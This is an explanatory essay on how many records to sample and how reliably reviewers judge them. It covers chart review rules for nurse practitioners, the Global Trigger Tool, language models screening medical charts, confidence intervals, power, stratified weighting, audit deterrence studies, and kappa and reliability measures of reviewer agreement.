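Georgia's rule for reviewing nurse practitioners' records combines a quota with triggers. *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Georgia NP?* (Turitzin, 2025) summarises the requirements. The physician must review and sign every record involving a prescription for a controlled substance, such as an opioid, each quarter. Every record with an adverse outcome must be reviewed within 30 days of the outcome's discovery, and 10 percent of all other patients' records at least once a year. The rule focuses review on the riskiest cases and still samples the rest, but a bad habit in routine care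 could go unnoticed for months.

Neither Mississippi's wording nor Turitzin's summary of Georgia's rule gives evidence for choosing 10 percent rather than 3 or 30 percent. Not all states set a figure. Florida leaves the number of charts to the agreement between the nurse practitioner and the physician, according to *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Florida NP?* (Turitzin, 2026). *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)* (Turitzin, 2026) reports that Tennessee sets a percentage for every 30 days, while in California the practice's own procedures can determine how many charts are reviewed. An undated notice in the New York State Education Department's *Current Issues in Nursing* requires a review at least every three months but leaves the number of charts to professional judgment.

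States differ in how much independence they want nurse practitioners to have, which could explain part of the variation. But the round numbers look more like convention than a calculation of how many charts a physician must read to detect poor care.

### Three ways to judge the same chart

How a reviewer judges a chart depends largely on the questions she has to answer, so the ruptured appendix case would look rather different under each of the usual methods.

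In an implicit review, the reviewer reads the whole chart and gives her professional opinion. She might think that the pain had moved in a way that suggested appendicitis and she would have ordered a scan. A colleague might think that few physicians would have scanned a man who was vomiting and had only a slight fever. Both can consider anything in the record, including details that nobody would think to put on a form. But both also know that the appendix ruptured, and neither has to explain how much this influenced their judgment.

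In a structured implicit review, the reviewer gives the same kind of opinion, but on separate parts of the care. She might rate the history, examination, tests and discharge plan separately before rating the care as a whole. She might find the tests adequate and the discharge plan poor. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), a study in which 127 physicians reviewed New York hospital records, describes such reviews as "subjective opinions based on guidelines".

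Some evidence suggests that these opinions track the quality of care. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* describes a form for rating four aspects of treatment and the overall quality of care in children's emergency medicine. Two specialists used it to assess the care of 178 children at four rural emergency departments. Their scores were associated with the rate of medication errors, an explicit measure.

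An explicit review uses criteria written in advance. For adults with abdominal pain, the criteria might be that the physician recorded a temperature, examined the abdomen again before discharge and told the patient when to come back. The man's chart passes on the temperature and the advice but fails on the second examination. Nearly any trained reader would reach the same result, so a nurse can do the review. But the criteria omit how the pain moved, which may have been the most important clue. The review also counts the second examination as missed, although the physician says she did it.

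### Weingart's comparison of nurses and physicians

Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) tested how closely explicit and implicit review agree. They took the records of 1,025 patients aged 65 or over who had been in 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut in 1994. All were insured by Medicare, the US public scheme for older people. Nurses reviewed the records explicitly and physicians reviewed them implicitly, and both looked for complications and problems with the quality of care.

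*Health Care Quality*, a US government summary of the study, reports that the two groups agreed poorly about quality. Their disagreement varied with the type of complication, and the table gives the largest differences in each direction.

| Question | Physicians said yes and nurses said no | Nurses said yes and physicians said no |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a complication? | Up to 14 percent of cases, for example medication-related errors | Up to 30 percent, for reopening of a surgical site |
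| Was there a problem with the quality of care? | Up to 31 percent, for bleeding after a procedure | Up to 52 percent, for hip fractures and falls among surgical patients |

The falls suggest one way such disagreements could arise. A nurse with a list of precautions can fault the hospital for each one that staff omitted, while a physician may think a frail patient would probably have fallen anyway. If so, they are answering different questions, and more training would not make them agree.

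All the explicit reviewers were nurses and all the implicit reviewers were physicians, so the disagreement could come from the method, the profession or both. To separate these effects, the study would have needed some nurses to give their opinions and some physicians to work from the criteria.

### The Global Trigger Tool

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 to measure harm across a whole hospital. The tool combines random sampling, a list of clues and professional judgment, and it requires much less labour than having physicians read every sampled chart in full. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works.

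1. The hospital draws a small random sample of charts from patients who have already gone home.
2. Two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search set parts of each chart for triggers. A trigger might be an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote.
3. When they find one, they read further to see whether the patient suffered harm. An antidote to morphine, for example, might point to an overdose, or a doctor might have given it as a precaution.
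4. They grade any harm on a scale that runs from temporary injury to death.
5. A physician examines their findings and signs off on them.

In this method, unlike under the 72-hour rule, reviewers use triggers only to decide where to look within a chart. The charts are a random sample, so the hospital can estimate how often harm occurs among all its patients.

Classen and colleagues applied the tool to 795 randomly chosen records from October 2004, drawn from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. They compared it with two methods that hospitals commonly used, automatic indicators based on discharge codes and voluntary reporting. The tool found 354 harms, the indicators found 35, and voluntary reporting found 4. The "ten times" in the paper's title fits the comparison with the indicators. The tool found almost 90 times as many harms as voluntary reporting did.

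About a third of the patients had suffered at least one harm. The reviewers did not judge whether the harms were preventable, so the count of 354 may include harms that did not result from mistakes. More than half of the harms that the three methods found were temporary and did not prolong the patient's stay.

The tool also missed some serious cases. The three counts add up to the study's total of 393 harms, so the researchers credited each harm to only one method. Eight of the harms ended in death, and the researchers credited four of these to the trigger tool and four to the discharge codes. A hospital that used the tool alone could have overlooked half of the deaths in this small group.

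At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed everything available on the same patients, including their earlier medical histories and financial records. Judged against this review, the tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had been harmed, the indicators 5.8 percent, and the voluntary reports none. The institute that created the tool partly funded the study, and every author had some affiliation with the institute, but bias toward the tool is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

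Both the tool and the fuller review depended on what staff had written down. Classen and his co-authors note that direct observation studies consistently find more harm than record reviews, because staff do not document every event. This is a point in favour of the airlines' approach, which uses direct observation.

Hospitals in many countries now use trigger tools. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, counts 53 triggers in the Global Trigger Tool and 18 in the older method it developed from. Only about one study in seven reported how often a trigger pointed to actual harm. Without that figure, a hospital cannot easily tell which triggers are worth a reviewer's time.

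### Language models that read every record

Reviewers sample records because reading takes time, but language models can do much of the reading faster. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review of research on cancer drugs, describes a system that cut the time needed to check about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes. A hospital with such a system could screen all its records, though deciding what to do with the results is harder.

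Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested how well gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, detected surgical site infections at Stanford. Infection specialists normally read patients' charts and apply written national definitions. The model caught every infection and would have reduced the specialists' screening by 66 percent. But it correctly cleared only 69.4 percent of the patients without an infection, so people still had to check many false alarms.

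False alarms become a bigger problem when the event is rare. The cancer review includes a study in which a model detected about 95 percent of drug harms and correctly cleared about 94 percent of the hospital visits without one, but only about 15 percent of its flags were right. Those figures fit together if roughly one visit in 90 involved a harm. Among 9,000 visits, the model would then catch 95 of 100 harms and raise about 530 false alarms among the other 8,900 visits. The review concludes that people should treat a flag as a reason to look at a chart, not as a final verdict.

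Missed diagnoses are harder to detect than infections because they have no short written definition. Marks and colleagues gave their 288 emergency records to six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and compared the answers with physicians' opinions, which came from a structured review. Two physicians had reviewed each record independently. They agreed on 81.9 percent of the records and settled the rest by discussion or with another reviewer.

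The models differed greatly in how often they flagged records. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 28 of the 39 missed diagnoses but also flagged 103 records that the physicians considered sound. GPT-5 mini caught 10 of the 39 and raised 31 false alarms. In the intensive-care group, it caught one of 18 missed diagnoses.

GPT-5 mini nevertheless agreed best with the physicians of all the models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its average agreement with individual physicians was 0.75, close to the 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.31. Most of the records contained no missed diagnosis, so a model could agree with the physicians most of the time by almost never finding a problem. A lenient human reviewer could do the same, so a careless approver could score very well in an audit that reported only an agreement rate.

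The researchers also asked how much time a model could save if it ranked the records by suspicion and physicians read only those above a cut-off. With a cut-off that kept at least 80 percent of the 39 missed diagnoses, reading time fell from 24 hours to 12.2, but up to seven of the missed diagnoses could have been among the records that no physician would read. The time saving is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best model and cut-off for each group using the same records on which they measured the saving. A hospital would have to choose before it knew which records contained missed diagnoses. However, the researchers last ran these models in March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

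Marks and his co-authors recommend using the models for a first screening and leaving the final judgment to clinicians. Reviewers then confirm or reject the model's flags, and the hospital also tests its model against their verdicts. To find what the model misses, reviewers would also have to read some of the records it cleared, ideally a random sample.

A reviewer who sees a model's verdict first may simply accept it. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) describes a relevant experiment using records of cancer patients who might have had skin reactions to treatment. One pair of trained reviewers reads the notes unaided. Another pair receives a model's draft assessment with supporting evidence, which they can verify, change or accept. The researchers measure how well the reviewers in each pair agree and how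 accurate they are compared with a specialist in skin reactions to cancer treatment. Both measures are necessary because two reviewers who accept the same wrong draft will agree with each other.

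## What a sample of cases can show

How many records to read, and which ones, depends on what the sample is for, whether the reader is a clinician or a language model. A sample that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another. An airline may want to estimate how common a fault is. A hospital may want to find the particular patients whose diagnoses its staff missed. A licensing board may want doctors to take more care because they know it might read any of their charts.

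The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases drawn, rather than their share of the total. Fifty flights drawn from 500,000 give about as precise an estimate as 50 drawn from 5,000. A rule such as Georgia's 10 percent therefore gives much more precise estimates for some clinicians than for others. It yields 5 charts from a nurse practitioner with 50 patients and 500 from one with 5,000.

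### Estimating how common a fault is

The FAA sets its minimum of 50 observations per fleet because a smaller number might not be representative. Suppose observers record an unstable approach on 8 of 50 flights, or 16 percent. On another 50 flights they might have recorded 5 or 12. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples:

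(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of flights and z is 1.96. For 8 flights out of 50, the interval for the airline's true rate runs from about 8 to 29 percent, or from one approach in twelve to more than one in four.

Samples become less reliable gradually as they shrink, with no sharp change at 50. *State of the art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a critical review for the French civil aviation authority, describes the designers' guidance, which varies with fleet size. Under that guidance, 50 or more randomly selected crews are enough in a large fleet, and 30 are enough in a smaller one, though with more risk of a wrong conclusion. An airline should treat a fleet of fewer than 20 crews as a set of case studies. If 5 of 30 flights have an unstable approach, the confidence interval for the rate is about 7 to 34 percent, only somewhat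 wider than for 50 flights.

Fifty flights are enough for a coarse diagnosis, such as distinguishing a callout that half the crews get wrong from one that only 5 percent get wrong, which is the FAA's example. If 25 of 50 crews get the callout wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate is 37 to 63 percent. If 2 of 50 do, it is about 1 to 13 percent.

All these intervals are valid only if the observed flights were chosen at random. An airline that schedules observations around its observers' rosters might rarely sample late-night departures, and observing more flights chosen in the same way would not correct this.

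### Testing whether a rate has changed

In the FAA circular's hypothetical example, unstable approaches fall from 16 percent of flights to 12 percent between two audits. The airline concludes that its changes were successful, "an improvement of 25 percent". The example does not give the number of flights, but the circular describes an audit of 300 flights elsewhere, so that is a reasonable size to assume. At that size, the first audit would have found 48 unstable approaches and the second 36.

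A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

The average of the two rates, p̄, is 14 percent, so z is 0.04 ÷ 0.028, or about 1.4. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, in only 5 percent of comparisons. It would produce a difference of four points or more in about 16 percent. The results are consistent with anything from a rise of 1.5 points to a fall of 9.5.

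The airline may well have improved, but audits of this size would probably not confirm it. If the true rate really fell from 16 to 12 percent, two audits of 300 flights would have only about a 29 percent chance of producing a significant result. For an 80 percent chance, which researchers call 80 percent power, the number of flights in each audit would have to be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

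Each audit would need to cover about 1,200 flights. If each observer took 10 to 15 flights, the audit would need 80 to 120 observers. Each flight takes three to four hours to write up, so the observers would spend at least 3,600 hours on write-ups.

The airline originally aimed to halve the rate to 8 percent, and about 255 flights per audit would be enough to detect a fall that large. Its audits were big enough for that, but too small to detect a fall to 12 percent. Keeping the 8 percent target was sensible either way. For unstable approaches, flight-data monitoring would also give the airline a far larger sample.

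According to Klinect and colleagues, LOSA reports also compare fleets. These comparisons can be even weaker. If one fleet has 8 unstable approaches in 50 flights and another has 16 in 50, the second rate is twice the first, but z is only 1.87, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A report that compares dozens of error rates will also contain some significant differences by chance, about two for every 40 rates that have not changed.

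### Finding a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a proportion p of cases, a randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − p. A sample of n independent cases is entirely free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty case is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one case in 1,000, a sample of 300 cases has a 26 percent chance of containing an example. A 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 cases. The table shows how differently the same samples perform at estimation and detection.

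| Cases sampled | 95 percent interval if 16 percent have a common fault | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 to 29 percent | 5 percent |
| 300 | 12 to 21 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,200 | 14 to 18 percent | 70 percent |
| 3,000 | 15 to 17 percent | 95 percent |

The formula also helps to judge Mississippi's limit of 20 charts a month. If a nurse practitioner makes a certain mistake with one patient in 100, a random sample of 20 charts has an 18 percent chance of including it. Over a year of 240 charts, the chance rises to 91 percent. Reviewing 20 charts a month could expose a regular habit within months, but it is a slow way to discover an uncommon one.

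These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she misses half of them, she needs about twice as many charts. A sample that finds one example will usually miss others, since a random 5 percent of charts will contain, on average, 5 percent of the faulty ones. A hospital that wants to find the patients it has harmed will find more of them by using triggers than by sampling at random.

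Even if a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of n cases, a fault could still be present in some proportion p of all cases. The chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, for samples larger than 30, when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. After 300 cases without an adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. For an airline with 1,000 flights a day, that rate would mean ten flights with an adverse event every day.

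The rule of three gives an upper limit, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If a reviewer finds nothing in 300 charts, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 percent whether the reviewer skimmed the charts or read them carefully, but only a careful reading justifies that limit.

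### Several cases from the same person

The calculations so far treat every case as independent, but cases handled by the same person tend to be alike. A captain who skips a cross-check on Monday will probably skip it on Thursday too, so the second flight adds less information than a flight with a different captain.

The correlation between cases from the same person, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different people and 1 if they are identical. If each person contributes m cases, the sample's variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

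1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 cases, ten from each of 30 people, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 300 cases are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 81. Reading more cases from the same 30 people helps less and less, and with ρ at 0.1 the total could never exceed the equivalent of 300 independent cases. Spreading the original 300 over 100 people, with three cases each, would make them equivalent to 250.

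This is why it matters that Joseph and Moulin count crews rather than flights, and why the FAA advises airlines to observe as many different crews as possible. At Regional Express, the 57 observed flights came from 30 crews, about two each. If ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 52 independent flights, so the airline would have lost little precision.

Anonymity makes the problem harder to measure. To estimate ρ, an auditor must know which cases belong to the same person, and LOSA observers record nothing that would reveal this. A random code for each person would be enough, but linking several flights to one code also makes it easier to guess who the pilot was.

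### Sampling risky cases more heavily

To take a stratified sample, reviewers divide the cases into groups, called strata, and then draw at random from each one. They can draw a larger share of the cases in riskier groups, as long as they know what share they took from each group.

Georgia's rule for nurse practitioners' records comes close to this. Suppose a practice has 1,000 records in a year. The physician must read all 100 that involve a controlled substance prescription or an adverse outcome. She also reads 90 of the other 900, chosen at random in this example. She finds serious faults in 10 of the 100 records and 3 of the 90.

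Dividing 13 faults by the 190 charts she read gives 6.8 percent, which is too high because risky charts are overrepresented. To correct this, she weights each chart by one divided by its chance of selection. The risky charts were certain to be selected, so each counts once. Each ordinary chart had a one-in-ten chance, so it counts ten times. The estimate is 10 × 1 + 3 × 10, or 40 faults in 1,000 records, which is 4 percent. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. It is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many samples.

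A single estimate can still be far from the true number. If the physician had drawn one more faulty chart among the ordinary ones, her estimate would have risen from 40 faults to 50. The smaller the share of a group she samples, the more each sampled faulty chart adds to the estimate, and the more the estimate depends on luck.

The FAA's advice creates a mild version of the same problem. Because of the 50-flight minimum, a small fleet with 10 percent of an airline's departures might account for a larger share of its observations. The airline would need to weight each fleet's results by its departures before quoting a rate for the whole operation. Extra observations at a troublesome airport need the same correction.

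The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used separate audits for estimation and detection. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also picks returns that look suspicious, examines particular issues in them and collects any unpaid tax. It does not use these targeted audits to estimate unreported individual income.

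Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* whether one sample could do both jobs. They used the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers and simulated different ways to pick 600 returns a year. In their risk-weighted method, a model predicts how much each return understates the tax owed and groups returns with similar predictions. The method then picks groups at random, favouring the riskier ones, and picks returns at random within them. Each return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can apply Horvitz–Thompson weights.

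| How the simulation picked returns | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimated rate | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5 percent | 14.7 percent | 53.1 percent |
| Highest predicted amount first | $43.6 million | 16.4 percent | 8.8 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Risk-weighted at random | $41.5 million | 0.4 percent | 31.0 percent | 37.6 percent |

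Auditing only the most suspicious returns found the most money but gave biased estimates for taxpayers as a whole. The risk-weighted method found nearly as much and was right on average, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from a random sample. An agency that needed a reliable annual figure might still prefer two separate samples. Henderson and his co-authors also found that choosing even a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias of the model's estimates by more than half.

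### Why flagged cases cannot give a rate

Weighting works only if every case has some chance of selection. When a hospital reviews only flagged records, unflagged records have no chance of selection, and no weighting of the flagged ones can make them represent the rest. In the study by Marks and colleagues, 11 percent of the patients who returned within 72 hours and needed admission had a missed diagnosis. That figure does not show how often the emergency department misses a diagnosis, because nobody read the charts of the patients who did not return.

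Mixing flagged and routine reviews can make a hospital's results hard to interpret. *Code S*, a study of a redesigned hospital peer-review process, reports that reviewers attributed a low percentage of cases to system errors, meaning faults in the hospital's processes. The researchers believed that routine reviews, done to renew doctors' credentials, had lowered the percentage, but they could not check this because their database did not separate the two kinds of review.

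The combined figure can be misleading. Suppose reviewers find errors in 20 percent of flagged cases and 1 percent of routine ones. With 100 flagged and 400 routine cases, the combined rate is 4.8 percent. If the hospital reviews 900 routine cases instead of 400, the rate falls to 2.9 percent, although the care has not changed. Recording why each case was reviewed would avoid the problem.

### What refusals do to a voluntary sample

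Crews can refuse a LOSA observer, so even a random list of flights can produce a biased sample. A crew that expects a difficult approach or knows it skips steps may be more likely to refuse. The observer then joins another flight, so the audit still reaches its planned total, and that total doesn't show whether any crews refused.

The size of the bias depends on how many crews refuse and how different they are. If r is the share that refuse, then:

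true rate = (1 − r) × rate among observed crews + r × rate among refusing crews

Suppose observers record unstable approaches on 16 percent of the flights they observe, and 10 percent of crews refuse to be observed. If the refusing crews have twice the observed rate, the true rate is 17.6 percent, which is only slightly higher. But from the observations alone, the rate among refusing crews could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14.4 to 24.4 percent. Fewer refusals would narrow this range, but a larger sample with the same refusal rate would not.

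Refusals could also create a false improvement. Suppose no crew refused in the FAA's first audit, some refused in the second, and the true rate of unstable approaches stayed at 16 percent. If 10 percent of crews refused, the observed rate would fall to 12 percent only if those crews had unstable approaches on 52 percent of their flights, which is hard to believe. If 25 percent refused, a rate of 28 percent among them would be enough.

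A few refusals are therefore tolerable, but neither Klinect and his co-authors nor the FAA says how many are too many. An airline can count refusals without recording who refused, and it should publish the count beside its results.

### Deterring carelessness

A sample can also change how people work before anyone reads a case. The effect depends on how likely a careless person thinks she is to be caught, and on what would happen to her then.

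Suppose a hospital reads a random 5 percent of charts, and a clinician is careless with 10 of her 100 patients. The hospital's chance of reading at least one of those 10 charts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If she is careless with 50, the chance is 92 percent. A fairly small sample can therefore expose habitual carelessness, as long as she cannot predict which charts the hospital will read. If the hospital read only prescriptions for controlled substances, she could be careful only with those.

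*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, each project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected some villages and told them, before construction began, that their projects would certainly be audited. To measure the result independently, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with the village's reported spending.

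In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the reduction was similar and the p-value was 0.034. One of his statistical adjustments reduced the effect on roads alone to 4.8 percentage points, so its exact size is uncertain. Because he had assigned audits to whole subdistricts, he allowed for the resemblance between neighbouring villages when he calculated these figures. He also had to drop about 12 percent of the villages, a few because they would not let engineers break up new asphalt, but audited villages were no more likely to be dropped than others.

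The threat of an audit appears to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages that knew auditors would come afterwards. But the threat had penalties behind it, since auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting, and officials could lose an election or, in rare cases, face prosecution. Missing spending fell most where the village head faced re-election within two years.

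Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were paperwork irregularities that did not prove theft. Some officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

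Olken compared a 4 percent chance of an audit with certainty, so his experiment does not show what a smaller increase would do. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested a smaller increase in Brazil. They worked with the federal audit agency to raise the annual chance of an audit from about 5 to 25 percent in 120 randomly chosen municipalities. The share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points. But they found no evidence that public health care improved, even though patients often complained of absent doctors and clinics that closed during opening hours.

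They suggest that penalties explain the difference. Officials who rigged a purchase risked fines and jail, and the law required them to document each step. Health workers risked at most their jobs, and auditors could not easily prove that a clinic had closed early. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only the chance of an audit, not the penalties.

A LOSA meets neither condition for deterrence. An airline that operates 1,000 flights a day and observes 300 flights a year covers fewer than one flight in a thousand, and it has promised not to punish anyone for what the observers see.

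## How far reviewers agree and what they miss

Even a well-chosen sample is only as useful as the judgments reviewers make about it. Nobody has a perfect list of the faults in a set of medical records, so researchers usually measure agreement instead, by giving the same records to several reviewers and comparing their answers. If two reviewers disagree about whether a doctor made a mistake, one of them must be wrong, though reviewers who agree may all be wrong too.

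### Kappa and related measures

Suppose two physicians read the same 100 charts and decide whether each patient suffered an adverse event, meaning harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness.

| | Physician B finds an adverse event | Physician B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A finds an adverse event | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Physician A finds none | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

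They agree on 90 of the 100 charts, but chance could explain most of that. Each physician flags 10 percent of the charts. If they did so at random, both would flag 1 percent of charts (0.1 × 0.1) and both would clear 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

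Here kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. When one physician flags a chart, the other agrees only half the time.

Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If each physician had flagged 50 charts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.8.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the records. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

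### How far physicians agree about care

Physicians agree moderately about whether medical care harmed a patient and much less about whether anyone was negligent. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) compared three independent reviews of 500 hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events but only 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones, and the confidence intervals for negligence reached as low as 0.05.

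The US Institute of Medicine had used data from reviews like these to estimate how many patients die from medical errors. Thomas and his co-authors found that the rate of adverse events varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. In the invented table, too, 15 percent of the patients count as having had an adverse event if one physician's flag is enough, but only 5 percent do if both physicians must flag the chart.

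Different studies can still find similar rates. *Errors in the report on medical errors* (2001) describes a study based on 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but rated only 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. The researchers concluded that the Institute of Medicine had overstated the number of deaths from errors.

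A reply in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001) suggested that many of the reviewers had unconsciously wanted to show that things were not so bad. It also pointed out that 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier study. But two groups of reviewers can report the same rate while picking out different deaths, so the similar rates are no reason to trust a verdict on a particular doctor.

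Reviewers agree more when the standards for good care are well established. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) had 12 reviewers complete 496 reviews of 70 patients' records, each covering a year of treatment. The reliability of a single review was 0.16 to 0.26 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition) and for a group of acute illnesses. It was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where the evidence about treatment is stronger.

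The reviewers were no less biased or erratic when they judged diabetes care. They scored better because they could see larger differences between patients' care. Reliability is a ratio:

reliability = variation between records ÷ (variation between records + variation between reviewers + noise)

A low figure can therefore mean that reviewers are inconsistent or that the care they are comparing varies little. A hospital whose physicians all practise well could get a low figure even with excellent reviewers.

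*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) reports a study of 313 frail older patients in which two reviewers read each of 180 charts. Reliability was 0.40 or lower for every rating of how staff had managed the patients, but above 0.40 for five ratings of patients' outcomes. Reviewers struggled to tell well-managed cases from badly managed ones, and some were consistently harsher than others.

Physicians and nurse practitioners also differed systematically, even though both gave the same kind of structured opinion. Weingart's comparison could not separate the effect of profession from that of method, but the 1997 results show that profession alone can affect reviewers' opinions.

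*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports some of the lowest figures for agreement between reviewers. Seventy-nine doctors reviewed 4,000 randomly chosen emergency admissions at 20 English hospital trusts. They had half a day's training and were paid £10 per review. For the 800 records that two doctors read, reliability was 0.026 for the number of errors and 0.105 for the overall quality of care.

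At the other extreme, *Can medical record reviewers reliably identify errors and adverse events* (2016) reports agreement figures between 0.52 and 0.72 for a 13-member board at an American teaching hospital. Software selected the cases on fixed criteria, such as a return within 72 hours, a death within 24 hours of admission or a complaint. All 13 members were emergency physicians trained to use the scoring form, and each scored every case independently on eight-point scales. They agreed most about the degree of medical error and least about adverse events.

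Skill alone probably does not explain the board's high figures. Flagged cases include both disasters and false alarms, which are easier to tell apart than the mostly uneventful charts in a random sample. The members also worked in the same department and may have shared its habits.

Most results fall between these extremes. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites one synthesis of earlier research with an average weighted kappa of 0.31 and another with a range of 0.32 to 0.70.

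### Why discussion does not help much

When reviewers disagree, hospitals commonly ask them to discuss the case. An American study published in 2000 tested whether this makes their ratings more reliable. Thirteen physicians completed 741 reviews of 95 records, all from patients with a serious complication such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. They first rated each record alone. Then they discussed it in pairs, clearing up factual misunderstandings and going over their differences, and rated it again.

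| Judgment | Comparison | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? | Within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did medical care cause the problem? | Between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | Within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| How good was the care overall? | Between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After two physicians discussed a record, they agreed much more with each other but hardly any more with physicians who had discussed the same record with someone else. A different pair would therefore often have reached a different answer.

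Partners agreed with each other more closely than strangers did even before they discussed a record, apparently because working together had taught them each other's standards. A peer-review committee that has met monthly for years may therefore reach unanimous verdicts that another hospital's committee would reject. The hospital could check this only by sending some of its cases to outsiders who had not seen the committee's scores.

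### Averaging independent reviews

Averaging works better than discussion because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviews:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a target R:

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

A common target for decisions about an individual is 0.8.

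| Reliability of one review | Average of two reviewers | Average of five reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 5 |

Five reviewers might be practical for a serious case about diabetes care, but 16 rarely would be. Reviews in the study by Marks and colleagues typically took five minutes a chart, so 16 reviewers would spend 80 minutes in total on each one.

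The 13-member board's intraclass correlation of 0.72 for medical error may measure the reliability of either a single reviewer or the average of the whole panel. If it refers to the average, the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.17 for one member, no better than in the other studies.

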